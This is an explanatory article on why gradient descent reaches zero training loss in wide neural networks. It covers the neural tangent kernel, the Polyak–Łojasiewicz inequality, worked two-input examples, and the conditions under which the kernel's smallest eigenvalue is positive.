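# Why gradient descent converges in over-parameterised neural networks: Gaussian initialisation and Lipschitz, smooth activations

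## The theorem and its terms

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training means choosing the weights so that the network's outputs match the known answers, or labels, on a set of example inputs. The standard method, gradient descent, repeatedly calculates how the total error (the loss) changes with each weight and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss is in general a non-convex function of the weights. It can have poor local minima and saddle points, so a method that uses only the local slope has no general guarantee of reaching the lowest value. Theorems from 2018 and 2019 provide such a guarantee for over-parameterised networks, which have far more weights than training examples.

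The theorems explain a puzzling experimental result. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing every label with a random one. A version of the Inception network with about 1.65 million weights matched 100% of the random training labels but scored 9.78% on new images, which is about chance. A plain network with a single hidden layer of 512 units, the closest of their models to the one in the theorem, matched 99.34% of the random labels. With the same settings, training on random labels took longer than training on the true ones by only a small constant factor.

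Zhang and colleagues also constructed a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights that can fit any labels on n inputs of dimension d, so it is no surprise that suitable weights exist. The puzzle is why gradient descent finds such weights from a random start, and any explanation has to hold even for labels that carry no information about the inputs. The theorem holds for such labels because the only thing it assumes about the labels is a bound on their size. For the same reason, it does not explain why networks fit true labels faster than random ones, a limitation of the early convergence proofs that Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*.

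### The network and its training

The simplest case has one hidden layer (H = 1). Many papers call it a two-layer network, since it has two sets of weights. For an input x, a list of d numbers, the output is

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ a_r σ(w_r·x), summed over r = 1, …, m.

The hidden layer has m units, and m is called its width. Each unit has its own weight vector w_r. It takes the inner product of w_r with the input and applies a fixed function σ, the activation, to the result. The network multiplies each unit's value by an output weight a_r, adds up the products and divides the sum by √m.

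Training lowers the squared loss L = ½ Σ (f(x_i) − y_i)², where the sum runs over the n training examples and y_i is the label of x_i. The residual is the vector of the n differences f(x_i) − y_i, so the loss is half its squared length. Gradient descent with step size η replaces the weights θ by θ − η∇L(θ) at every step. Gradient flow is the idealised version with infinitely small steps, in which the weights follow the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Proofs are shorter for gradient flow, so several papers start with it and then show that the result still holds for finite steps.

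Convergence is linear when the loss shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step. It is called linear because the logarithm of the loss, plotted against the number of steps, falls at least as fast as a straight line. The loss itself decays exponentially, so if 1,000 steps cut it to a tenth, 2,000 steps cut it to a hundredth. Reaching an error of ε takes a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε).

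An activation σ is Lipschitz if its slope is bounded, meaning that |σ(z) − σ(z′)| ≤ c|z − z′| for some constant c and all z, z′. It is smooth if its slope σ′ satisfies the same inequality, which bounds its curvature. The guiding example is softplus, log(1 + e^z). It meets both conditions, and its slope rises gradually from 0 to 1. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), which equals z for positive z and 0 otherwise, is Lipschitz but not smooth because its slope jumps at zero. The square function has constant curvature, so it is smooth, but it is not Lipschitz because its slope grows without limit.

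Gaussian initialisation means drawing each initial weight independently from a normal distribution, here with mean 0 and variance 1, without regard to the data.

The architecture (the layers, their widths and the connections between units) is fixed during training, and only the weights change. Whoever applies the theorem chooses the width beforehand. The required width grows with the number of examples, so no single network meets the requirement for every data set. The known guarantees are weaker for a network whose width was chosen for other reasons. *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (2026) gives a convergence rate with no conditions on initialisation, data, depth or width, but only to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero and the loss may still be high.

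### The statement for one hidden layer

The theorem involves a matrix that depends on the inputs and the activation, and on neither the labels nor the width. For each pair of training inputs, take the gradients of the two outputs with respect to the weights and form their inner product. The resulting n-by-n matrix is the kernel matrix. Its expectation over the random initial weights is the population kernel matrix K, and for the hidden weights its entries are

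K_ij = c_σ (x_i·x_j) E[σ′(w·x_i) σ′(w·x_j)],

where w is a standard Gaussian vector and c_σ is a constant fixed by the activation. The smallest eigenvalue of K is λ0. The output weights contribute a further matrix, which can only raise the smallest eigenvalue, and the proof drops it for simplicity.

The version that this account takes as its reference comes from Du, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*. Their main results concern deeper networks; with one hidden layer, the theorem for fully connected networks reads as follows. Take n inputs of length one, no two of them parallel (so no two are equal or opposite), with labels below some constant in size. Let the activation be Lipschitz, smooth, analytic and not a polynomial, where analytic means that it agrees with its Taylor series around every point. Draw all weights from the standard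 normal distribution and pick an acceptable probability of failure δ. If the width satisfies

m ≥ C · max{ n⁴/λ0⁴, n/δ, n² log(n/δ)/λ0² }

for a suitable constant C, and the step size η is at most a small constant times λ0/n², then with probability at least 1 − δ the loss after k steps obeys

L(k) ≤ (1 − ηλ0/2)^k · L(0) for every k = 1, 2, 3, …

Since λ0 cannot exceed a constant, the n⁴/λ0⁴ term dominates unless δ is very small. This term keeps the kernel matrix stable during training. The n/δ term gives the hidden layer's output roughly unit length at the start, and the logarithmic term brings the initial kernel matrix close to K. At the largest permitted step size, the factor in the bound is 1 minus a constant times λ0²/n², so the number of steps needed for a given accuracy grows like n²/λ0².

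The required width does not depend on the target accuracy, so the training loss of a single, sufficiently wide network tends to zero. The probability is only over the draw of the initial weights. The inputs can be any fixed list that meets the conditions, and they need not come from a Gaussian or any other distribution. The bound covers only the training loss, so a network that satisfies it may still do no better than chance on new inputs, as the classifiers with random labels did.

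### The full list of assumptions

The theorem has more conditions than the three that summaries usually mention, which are width, random weights and non-parallel inputs. Some of the conditions are part of the definition of the network or the training rule.

| Ingredient | What the theorem assumes | What it does in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Length one, no two parallel | Non-parallel inputs make λ0 positive; unit length shortens the algebra |
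| Labels | Bounded by a constant | Keeps the initial loss at order n |
| Activation: slope | Lipschitz | Limits how far the outputs and gradients can change |
| Activation: curvature | Smooth | Limits how fast the kernel matrix changes as the weights move |
| Activation: form | Analytic, not a polynomial | Makes λ0 positive, together with non-parallel inputs |
| Initial weights | Independent standard normal draws in both layers | Brings the initial kernel matrix close to K |
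| Output scaling | A factor 1/√m | Keeps the outputs moderate while each unit moves very little |
| Width | At least of order n⁴/λ0⁴ | Keeps kernel drift below a fraction of λ0 |
| Loss | Squared error, with no penalty on large weights | Makes the change in the outputs proportional to the residual |
| Gradients | Exact, over all n examples at every step | Removes sampling noise |
| Step size | Constant, at most of order λ0/n² | Keeps second-order errors small |
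| Network | One output, no bias terms, both layers trained | Fixes the form of the kernel matrix |

Several of these conditions are conveniences. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) remarked in an earlier paper on the ReLU case, *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, that inputs need only have lengths between two positive constants, though the required width then depends on the ratio of the two. The ban on polynomials adds little, because the Lipschitz condition already excludes every polynomial of degree two or more, since its slope is unbounded. The ban additionally excludes only straight lines.

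The theorem requires the gradient to be computed on the full training set at each step. Ordinary practice, including the random-label experiments, uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples. Du and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they believed their analysis would extend to stochastic gradient descent with the same linear rate, but they left the proof to future work.

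Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, proved a two-layer convergence theorem in Lean, a language in which software checks every step of a proof. This required him to address further conditions that informal proofs usually pass over. He had to prove that the gradient flow exists and is unique, and that the set of favourable initial draws has a well-defined probability. He also had to specify how he measured the distance between two sets of weights.

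Zhu's theorem closely resembles the 2019 statement but differs from it in several ways. It concerns gradient flow, so it has no step size. The activation itself must be bounded, which admits the hyperbolic tangent and excludes softplus. The network has bias terms, which stay fixed during training. Hidden units are initialised in pairs with the same input weights and opposite output weights, so the initial output is exactly zero. The formal theorem assumes λ0 > 0, whereas the 2019 paper derives it from the non-parallel inputs.

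### Where the result came from

Four papers that first appeared in 2018 built the argument. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, named the kernel and studied networks of any depth as the widths of the hidden layers tend to infinity. They assumed Gaussian initial weights and, for the training result, a Lipschitz activation with a bounded second derivative. The squared loss is convex in the network's outputs but not in its weights, so they followed the outputs. In the infinite-width limit, the kernel is deterministic and stays constant during training. This result holds over any fixed, finite training time, so it does not show that a network of a given finite width reaches zero loss.

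Li and Liang (2018), in *Learning Overparameterized Neural Networks via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Data*, studied a two-layer ReLU classifier of finite width, trained with the cross-entropy loss on data that fall into well-separated clusters. They observed that in wider networks, a given hidden unit switches on or off less often for a given input during a fixed number of steps. The weights stay near their random start, where the network behaves almost as if its pattern of active units were frozen. The main theorem bounds the error on new data, and by treating each example as its own cluster, they concluded that the same method can fit arbitrary labels. However, the width the theorem requires grows polynomially with 1/ε, where ε is the target error, so it does not guarantee that the error falls to zero at any finite width.

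Du and colleagues removed that dependence later in 2018 for two-layer ReLU networks with squared loss. They combined the observation that units rarely switch with an analysis of the kernel matrix, and proved that the matrix stays close to its initial value throughout training. A width of order n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³) then suffices for linear convergence to zero training loss. Their main theorems cover training only the hidden weights, with the output weights fixed at +1 or −1. A further theorem covers gradient flow on both layers.

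The 2019 paper by Du and colleagues replaced ReLU with smooth activations and trained every layer. For one hidden layer, this lowered the power of n in the required width from six to four. Its larger contribution was to deep networks, where a change in one layer passes through all the layers above it and the required width depends on how the layers connect. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song obtained results for deep ReLU networks at about the same time, as did Zou and colleagues.

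### The three steps of the proof

The proof tracks the residual, which changes at each small step by approximately −η times the product of the current kernel matrix and the residual. If the smallest eigenvalue of that matrix stays at or above λ0/2, every component of the residual shrinks at a guaranteed rate, whatever the labels are. The difficult part is showing that the eigenvalue stays at or above λ0/2 throughout training.

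K is a matrix of inner products, so its eigenvalues cannot be negative, but one of them could be zero. Some combination of errors on the training examples would then have no guarantee of shrinking. The conditions on the inputs and on the form of the activation rule this out, so the smallest eigenvalue, λ0, is positive. This result does not depend on training or on the network's width.

At the start of training, the network's kernel matrix is an average over m random hidden units, and K is the expectation of that average. Once m exceeds a constant times n² log(n/δ)/λ0², with high probability the difference between the two matrices stretches no vector by a factor of more than λ0/4. The smallest eigenvalue of the network's kernel matrix is then at least 3λ0/4.

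The kernel matrix changes as the weights move, and the proof tolerates a further change of up to λ0/4. Du and colleagues bound the total movement of the hidden weights by a constant times n/λ0, independently of the width. Spread over m units, this is an average movement of about n/(λ0√m) per unit. With a smooth activation, the kernel matrix stays within the λ0/4 limit as long as the average movement is below a small constant times λ0/n. This requires m to be at least of order n⁴/λ0⁴, the dominant term in the theorem.

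The proof uses induction over the steps to avoid circularity, since the bound on movement assumes that the loss has been falling at the stated rate, and the loss falls at that rate only if the weights have moved little. If the rate has held up to step k, the weights are still close to their initial values, so the smallest eigenvalue is still at least λ0/2 and the rate holds at step k + 1. Gradient flow has no discrete steps, so Zhu instead considered the first moment at which the weights could leave the permitted region and showed that no such moment occurs.

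## The kernel matrix and the speed of training

The convergence proof starts from the equation for how the residual changes during training. This equation follows from the chain rule and holds at any width, as long as the outputs are differentiable in the weights.

### The equation of motion

Write u for the residual, so that u_i = f(x_i) − y_i, and K(t) for the network's own kernel matrix at time t. K alone remains the fixed population matrix. The loss is ½ Σ u_j², so its gradient is Σ u_j ∇f(x_j), and gradient flow moves the weights with velocity

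dθ/dt = −Σ_j u_j ∇f(x_j).

The output on x_i then changes at the rate ∇f(x_i)·dθ/dt. Since the labels are constant, the residual changes at the same rate:

du_i/dt = −Σ_j [∇f(x_i)·∇f(x_j)] u_j, or du/dt = −K(t)u.

The bracket is the (i, j) entry of the kernel matrix. The diagonal entries measure how fast training on an example reduces the error on that example, and the off-diagonal entries measure how correcting the error on one example affects the output for another.

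The loss L(t) = ½|u|² changes at the rate −u·K(t)u. If every eigenvalue of K(t) is at least λ0/2, then u·K(t)u is at least (λ0/2)|u|², which equals λ0 times the loss. The loss therefore falls at a rate of at least λ0 times its current value, so L(t) ≤ e^(−λ0 t) L(0).

Gradient descent takes finite steps, and the gradients of the outputs change a little over the course of each one. Du and colleagues separated this effect in their 2019 proof:

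u(k+1) = (I − ηK(k)) u(k) + remainder,

where I is the identity matrix. The weights move a distance proportional to η, and the gradients change in proportion to that distance, so the remainder is of order η². Its exact bound depends on the smoothness of the activation. Expanding the squared length of the new residual gives

|u(k+1)|² = |u(k)|² − 2η u(k)·K(k)u(k) + 2u(k)·remainder + |u(k+1) − u(k)|².

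The second term removes at least ηλ0 times the squared length of the residual. If the step size is small enough, the remainder is at most ηλ0/8 times the length of the residual, and the last term is at most ηλ0/8 times its squared length. Together they add back at most three eighths of what the second term removed. Each step therefore multiplies the squared length of the residual by at most 1 − 5ηλ0/8, which is slightly smaller than the theorem's factor of 1 − ηλ0/2.

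### Linear convergence without convexity

The same calculation gives a relation between the gradient and the loss. The squared length of Σ u_j ∇f(x_j) is exactly u·K(t)u, so

½|∇L|² ≥ λ_min L,

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of K(t). This is a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality: half the squared gradient is at least a positive constant μ times the height of the function above its minimum, which here is zero. Where it holds, the gradient can vanish only at a global minimum.

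Boris Polyak showed in 1963 that this inequality is enough for gradient descent to converge linearly. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016) gave a proof of a few lines in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*. If the gradient of L is Lipschitz with constant β, a step of size 1/β lowers L by at least |∇L|²/(2β). By the inequality, this decrease is at least μ/β times the gap between L and its minimum, so each step multiplies the gap by at most 1 − μ/β. The proof does not require convexity. One of the paper's examples, x² + 3 sin²(x), satisfies the inequality with μ = 1/32, although its curvature varies between −4 and 8.

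Over-parameterised networks need an argument of this kind because their loss is not convex even close to a solution. In *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) traced this to the shape of the solution set. With more weights than examples, the solutions typically form a continuous curved surface, whereas the minimisers of a convex function form a convex set.

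The smallest case is a network with two weights, a and b, and output ab, trained on one example with input 1 and label 1. The loss is L = ½(ab − 1)², and the solutions form the curve ab = 1. The midpoint between two distinct points on the same branch of this curve has ab > 1 and therefore positive loss, however close the points are, so the loss is not convex near any solution. The kernel matrix is the single number a² + b², and ½|∇L|² = (a² + b²)L. This number is at least 2 on the solution curve. It is zero at a = b = 0, where the gradient is also zero but the loss is ½, so gradient descent started there never moves.

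A deep network also has such points, so the inequality cannot hold for all weights, but it only has to hold at the weights that training reaches. Liu, Zhu and Belkin proved a result that depends on B, the Lipschitz constant of the outputs as a function of the weights. If the inequality holds with constant μ in a ball of radius 2B|u(0)|/μ around the initial weights, then the ball contains a solution and gradient descent converges to one linearly. In the setting of the theorem, B and |u(0)| are both at most of order √n, so the radius is of order n/λ0, the same order as the bound on weight movement in the 2019 proof. The kernel matrix can change considerably inside the ball as long as its smallest eigenvalue stays above μ, and keeping the matrix nearly constant is one way to ensure this.

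A positive smallest eigenvalue is also necessary for a guarantee that covers all labels. Liu and colleagues noted that if K(t) has a zero eigenvalue at some setting of the weights, one can choose labels that make the residual a corresponding eigenvector. The gradient is then zero even though the loss is not. *Fit without fear* (2021) points out that K(t) always has a zero eigenvalue when the network has fewer weights than examples, because the rank of the matrix cannot exceed the number of weights. With enough weights, whether the smallest eigenvalue is positive depends on the inputs and the activation.

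The inequality also extends the result to stochastic gradient descent, which the 2019 paper left open. Karimi and colleagues proved that, for a general function satisfying the inequality, the method with a constant step size converges linearly only down to an error level proportional to the step size, because the sampling noise persists. When a network can fit every example, this noise vanishes at a solution because each example's gradient is zero there. Liu and colleagues proved that in this case, with high probability, stochastic gradient descent with a sufficiently small constant step size converges to a solution, and that the expected loss falls linearly.

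Aich, Aich and Wade (2025), in *From Sublinear to Linear*, tracked the ratio of the squared gradient to the remaining loss in networks of ordinary width. On a two-class version of the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST, the ratio stayed above a positive value and the loss fell geometrically as long as training was stable. In one network of width 1,024, trained with a step size of 0.001, the weights drifted far from their starting values and the ratio dropped. Halving the step size cut the final drift from 1.870 to 0.158 and restored the geometric fall in loss. The inequality can therefore describe training well below the width the proof requires, but too large a step size can carry the weights out of the region where it holds.

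### Two inputs and a sine activation

The whole calculation is short for two training inputs. In this example, the inputs have length one and are 60 degrees apart, and the activation is σ(z) = sin z, which meets all the theorem's conditions. We train only the hidden weights and set the constant c_σ to 1.

The slope of the activation is cos z, so the entries of K require the average of cos(w·x_i) cos(w·x_j) over Gaussian w. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the two inputs. Then p = w·x_i and q = w·x_j are standard normal variables with correlation ρ. The product cos p cos q equals ½[cos(p − q) + cos(p + q)], and the mean of the cosine of a centred normal variable with variance s² is e^(−s²/2). Since p − q and p + q have variances 2 − 2ρ and 2 + 2ρ, the average is ½(e^(ρ−1) + e^(−ρ−1)), or cosh(ρ)/e. Each entry of K is therefore

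ρ·cosh(ρ)/e.

The matrix entries are 0.568 on the diagonal, where ρ = 1, and 0.207 off the diagonal, where ρ = ½. The eigenvalues are their sum, 0.775, and their difference, 0.360. The first has eigenvector (1, 1), which corresponds to equal errors in both outputs, and the second has eigenvector (1, −1), which corresponds to opposite errors. The smaller eigenvalue is λ0.

At infinite width, the kernel matrix stays equal to K and the remainder vanishes, so every step multiplies the residual by I − ηK. With η = 1, each step multiplies the shared error by 0.225 and the opposite error by 0.640. The shared error therefore falls below 1% of its initial value in four steps, and the opposite error does so in eleven.

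Suppose that both outputs start at zero and the labels are 1 and 0. The second output is already correct, but the first step raises it to 0.207 while raising the first output to 0.568. This happens because the two inputs are similar, so the update for one affects the other. After three steps the errors are −0.137 and 0.125. Their average is now close to zero, and the remaining steps mainly reduce the difference between them.

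### The proved step size

The permitted step size is of order λ0/n², and the n² comes from the last term in the expansion above, the squared change in the outputs. Du and colleagues bounded this term in 2018 by η²n²|u(k)|². Each output's gradient has at most constant length, so every entry of the kernel matrix is at most a constant, and an n-by-n matrix with such entries stretches a vector by a factor of at most order n. The useful term in the expansion removes at least ηλ0|u(k)|², so η must be at most of order λ0/n² for the last term to be a small fraction of this.

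The estimate of about (n²/λ0²)·log(1/ε) steps to reduce the loss to a fraction ε of its initial value is higher than necessary, because it takes the worst case for each term separately. The harmful term is largest when the residual lies along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, and the useful term is smallest when the residual lies along the eigenvector with the smallest, so the two worst cases cannot occur together. For a fixed matrix K, |Ku|² is at most λ_max times u·Ku, so a step size of 1/λ_max is safe. Since λ_max is at most of order n, the step size can be of order 1/n, which reduces the number of steps to order (n/λ0)·log(1/ε). Liu and colleagues prove this for sufficiently wide networks with smooth activations, using a step size that depends on a bound for λ_max and on a curvature term that vanishes as the width grows.

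In the two-input example, λ0/n² is 0.09. At that step size, the slower error takes 140 steps to fall below 1% of its initial value, compared with 11 at η = 1. The infinite-width dynamics remain stable up to η = 2/0.775, or about 2.6.

The proved convergence rate does not depend on the width once the width exceeds the threshold. But in 2018, Du and colleagues found that wider networks converged faster at a fixed step size in simulations with 1,000 random points on a sphere and random labels. They believed this was because the kernel matrix changes less in a wider network, so its smallest eigenvalue stays larger.

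### Which errors vanish first

The smallest eigenvalue sets a guaranteed minimum speed, and the largest sets a maximum. *A Comparative Analysis of the Optimization and Generalization Property* (2019) states that the squared gradient norm lies between 2λ_min and 2λ_max times the loss, in the scaling used here. The actual speed between these limits depends on the direction of the residual.

If the kernel matrix stays close to K, the residual splits into n independent parts, one along each eigenvector v_i of K. Each step multiplies the i-th part by 1 − ηλ_i. With a step size below 1/λ_max, the parts with large eigenvalues vanish first, and those with small eigenvalues can persist for a very long time. Arora and colleagues turned this into an estimate of the training error for two-layer ReLU networks in which only the hidden weights are trained:

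|u(k)| = √( Σ_i (1 − ηλ_i)^(2k) (v_i·y)² ) ± ε.

The labels y appear in place of the initial residual because the initial weights are scaled down until the initial outputs are almost zero. Unlike the earlier theorem's upper bound, this formula gives the loss itself and depends on the labels, but it needs a much greater width. At the initial scale the result requires, the required width is of order n⁸/(λ0⁴δ⁶ε⁴), so it grows as the allowed error ε shrinks.

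Arora and colleagues used the formula to explain why networks fit true labels faster than random ones. They took 10,000 images from two classes of MNIST, did the same for CIFAR10, and labelled the two classes in each set +1 and −1. On the MNIST images, the eigenvalues of K fell off quickly. The true labels lay mostly along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, whereas random labels spread almost evenly over all of them. When the researchers trained a network of width 10,000 on each kind of label, the loss fell faster for the true labels. Training was extremely slow in a worst case they constructed by using the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue as the labels. The CIFAR10 images gave similar results.

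These experiments are far outside the range the proof covers. The width equalled n, and the step size was 0.001, far above λ0/n², which cannot exceed 5 × 10⁻⁹ for 10,000 examples with this kernel. The three kinds of labels still followed the order given by the formula.

The eigenvectors depend only on the inputs, so their alignment with true labels reflects a relation between images and classes. The two-input example shows a simple form of it. The large eigenvalue belongs to equal outputs on the two inputs, so labels that agree on similar inputs are quick to fit. Arora and colleagues made this precise with the quantity

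S = Σ_i (v_i·y)²/λ_i,

which is large when the labels have sizeable parts along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. If each label is (b·x_i)^p for a fixed unit vector b, with p equal to 1 or to an even number, then S is at most 9p² for any number of examples. For random labels of ±1, the average of S is the sum of the 1/λ_i. The eigenvalues of this kernel add up to n/2, so that average is at least 2n.

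S also appears in Arora and colleagues' bound on the error on new data, which is about √(2S/n) for a loss between 0 and 1. For linear labels, the bound tends to zero as n grows. For random labels with S = 2n, it equals 2, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1. When they replaced a growing share of the true labels with random ones, the test error and the bound rose together.

*Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) applies the same reasoning to data sets in which some labels are wrong. Correct labels align much better than false ones with the large-eigenvalue directions, so gradient descent fits the correct labels sooner. This advantage applies early in training, but the loss finally approaches zero at the rate set by λ0 for both true and random labels, unless the labels have no component along the last eigenvector.

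### What the squared loss contributes

*Global convergence of Gradient Descent*, a set of lecture notes by Du and Rangarajan (2022), derives the equation of motion for a general loss. The outputs change at a rate of minus the kernel matrix times g, where g_i is the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the output f(x_i). The kernel matrix at given weights is the same for every loss. With squared loss, g is the residual, which makes the equation linear and allows the separation into eigenvectors.

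For the linear rate alone, it is enough that the loss is strongly convex in the outputs, meaning that its curvature stays above a positive constant. The squared derivative is then at least a constant times the remaining loss, and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality follows with a different constant.

Logistic loss, a standard choice for classification, does not have this property. For a label y of +1 or −1, it equals log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), which is positive for every finite output and approaches zero only as y·f(x) tends to infinity. Once an example is well fitted, the loss and the size of its derivative are both close to e^(−y·f(x)). Under gradient flow with a fixed kernel matrix, the loss then falls at a rate proportional to its own square, so it decays like 1/t.

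The difference is large even for a single example. For one input from the sine example, with kernel value 0.568, label 1 and initial output 0, gradient flow reduces the squared loss to 0.0001 by time 7.5, but the logistic loss doesn't reach that value until about time 17,600. The slower convergence matters less for classification than it seems, because every example is already classified correctly once the total logistic loss is below log 2, or about 0.69.

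Karimi and colleagues noted that for logistic regression, which applies this loss to a linear model, the inequality holds on every bounded region, so convergence is linear if the weights stay bounded. But when the model can fit all the labels, minimising the loss pushes the outputs towards infinity. The weights eventually leave every bounded region, and the constant in the inequality shrinks towards zero. This also undermines the other half of the convergence proof, which shows that the weights always stay within a fixed distance of their starting point.

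## When the smallest eigenvalue is positive

The convergence theorem requires λ0 to be positive. Du and colleagues proved in 2019 that λ0 is positive if no two inputs are parallel and the activation is analytic and not a polynomial. Their proof gives no lower bound on λ0, so it does not show how wide the network must be or how many steps training takes.

### The proof for one hidden layer

K is a matrix of inner products, so for any list u of n numbers

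u·Ku = c_σ E|Σ u_i σ′(w·x_i) x_i|².

Suppose that K has a zero eigenvalue, and let u be a corresponding eigenvector. The left side is then zero. The right side is the average of a continuous function of w that is never negative, and the Gaussian density is positive everywhere, so this function must be zero at every w:

Σ u_i σ′(w·x_i) x_i = 0 for all w.

The rest of the proof shows that every u_i is then zero, which contradicts the choice of u.

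Differentiate the equation n − 2 times with respect to w. Each differentiation raises the order of the derivative of σ by one and contributes another factor of x_i, which gives

Σ u_i σ⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾(w·x_i) x_i^⊗(n−1) = 0 for all w.

Here x^⊗k is the k-th tensor power of x, the array of all products of k coordinates of x. For k = 2, it is the d-by-d matrix with entries x_i x_j.

The (n−1)-th tensor powers of n non-parallel vectors are linearly independent. To isolate the i-th term, choose for every other input x_j a vector v_j that is perpendicular to x_j but not to x_i. Such a vector exists because x_i and x_j are not parallel. Now multiply the n − 1 numbers v_j·x together. The product is a weighted sum of the entries of x^⊗(n−1). It is zero when x is any of the other inputs, and non-zero when x is x_i. Taking the same weighted sum of the equation removes every term except the i-th and leaves

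u_i σ⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾(w·x_i) = 0 for all w.

As w varies, w·x_i takes every real value. If u_i were not zero, the (n−1)-th derivative of σ would vanish everywhere, and σ would be a polynomial of degree at most n − 2. The theorem excludes polynomials, so every u_i is zero.

The published proof follows the same plan but has some indexing errors. After n − 2 differentiations of σ′, it has the n-th derivative of σ instead of the (n−1)-th, and it uses a lemma about n-th tensor powers instead of (n−1)-th powers. The companion lemma for the output weights concerns the matrix with entries E[σ(w·x_i)σ(w·x_j)], but it includes a factor x_i that this matrix does not have. The conclusions still hold. For the output weights, n − 1 differentiations of Σ u_i σ(w·x_i) = 0 give the same equation.

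Du and colleagues used analyticity to find a single w at which all n derivatives are non-zero. If we treat one input at a time, we don't need such a w, so n − 1 continuous derivatives are enough.

The sum Σ u_i σ′(w·x_i) x_i is the gradient of the function

g(w) = Σ u_i σ(w·x_i).

K therefore has a zero eigenvalue exactly when g is constant for some nonzero u. This test also works for ReLU. The combination Σ u_i f(x_i) of the network's outputs is proportional to Σ a_r g(w_r), so when g is constant, training the hidden weights cannot change it. If the same combination of the labels has a different value, the network cannot fit them at any width.

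### Polynomial activations

With the linear activation σ(z) = z, the slope is 1 and K is a multiple of the matrix of inner products x_i·x_j. This matrix has rank at most d, so K has a zero eigenvalue whenever n > d. The network computes a linear function of the input at any width, and a linear function cannot match arbitrary labels on more than d inputs.

With σ(z) = z², the slope is 2z and the entries of K are proportional to (x_i·x_j)². Each (x_i·x_j)² is the inner product of the second tensor powers of x_i and x_j, which have at most d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, so K has rank at most d(d + 1)/2. In ten dimensions, the linear activation can fit arbitrary labels on at most 10 inputs and the square on at most 55. When d is large, the limit for the square can far exceed the size of the training set. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the limit is about 4.7 million, compared with 50,000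 training images.

A polynomial of higher degree p raises the limit to order d^p. *Effect of Activation Functions on the Training of Overparametrized Neural Nets* (Panigrahi, Shetty and Goyal, 2019) states that the smallest eigenvalue is exactly zero if the inputs span a space of dimension at most of order n^(1/p). Adding unused coordinates to the inputs does not help, because it does not change that dimension.

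For a fixed number of examples n, we need not exclude all polynomials. The proof above requires only a non-zero (n−1)-th derivative, so any polynomial of degree n − 1 or more gives a positive λ0 for n non-parallel inputs. Excluding polynomials is necessary only if a single activation must work for every n.

### Opposite inputs

Sine and the hyperbolic tangent are odd functions, meaning that σ(−z) = −σ(z). A network with an odd activation and no biases gives opposite outputs on opposite inputs. If x and −x both have the label 1, gradient descent cannot reduce the loss on the pair below 1 at any width. In the test above, g(w) = σ(w·x) + σ(−w·x) is zero for all w.

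Softplus can fit any labels on a single opposite pair, so the non-parallel condition is sufficient but not always necessary. However, softplus satisfies

σ(z) − σ(−z) = z,

and so does ReLU. The difference f(x) − f(−x) is then a linear function of x for every choice of weights. A linear function in d dimensions cannot take arbitrary values at more than d points, so with more than d opposite pairs K has a zero eigenvalue. *Generalization error of minimum weighted norm and kernel interpolation* (2020) uses the same kind of data set to show that the tangent kernel on the sphere can be singular.

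The smallest example in the plane is a regular hexagon centred at the origin, which has three opposite pairs. Let a, b and c be three consecutive corners, so that c = b − a. Every softplus network without biases then satisfies

f(c) − f(−c) = [f(b) − f(−b)] − [f(a) − f(−a)].

The network cannot fit labels that violate this equation, even though all six inputs are distinct and softplus is the theorem's main example of an activation.

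### Unit length and biases

Real inputs rarely have length one. Dividing each input by its length satisfies the theorem's condition, but it merges all points on the same ray from the origin. For example, a photograph and a copy at half the brightness become identical if the pixel values are proportional to brightness. If the two have different labels, no function of the normalised inputs can fit both.

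Even if the inputs keep their original lengths, K is singular for the inputs x and 2x in a ReLU network without biases, because σ(2z) = 2σ(z) and so doubling the input doubles the output. The hyperbolic tangent does not satisfy this relation and can separate the two inputs. An input of zero also makes K singular, because all its gradients with respect to the hidden weights vanish, which leaves a row of zeros in K. *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs* (2021) gives this as an example of a tangent kernel that is not positive definite.

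Appending a constant coordinate before normalising removes all these cases. Two vectors (x, 1) and (x′, 1) are parallel only if x = x′, so distinct inputs give non-parallel vectors, which remain non-parallel after division by their lengths. Opposite unit vectors x and −x become perpendicular. The weight on the extra coordinate acts as a bias that starts at a random Gaussian value and changes during training.

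Panigrahi and colleagues used a variant in which inputs that are well separated in distance are also well separated in direction. They scaled the whole data set so that no input was longer than 1/√2, added one coordinate to bring each length to 1/√2, and added a constant coordinate of 1/√2.

A very large constant makes λ0 small, though still positive. Two inputs x and x′ extended by a constant c form an angle of at most |x − x′|/c, so all inputs become nearly parallel when c is very large.

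### Weaker conditions on the activation

The proof by differentiation does not apply to ReLU, but Du and colleagues had shown in 2018, by a separate argument, that non-parallel inputs are enough in that case. Carvalho, Costa and colleagues (2025) covered both cases in *The positivity of the neural tangent kernel*. They assumed that the activation is continuous, differentiable almost everywhere and not a polynomial. The smallest eigenvalue is then positive if the network has trained biases and the inputs are distinct. Without biases, the result requires that no input is a multiple of another. Both results are for infinitely wide networks of any depth.

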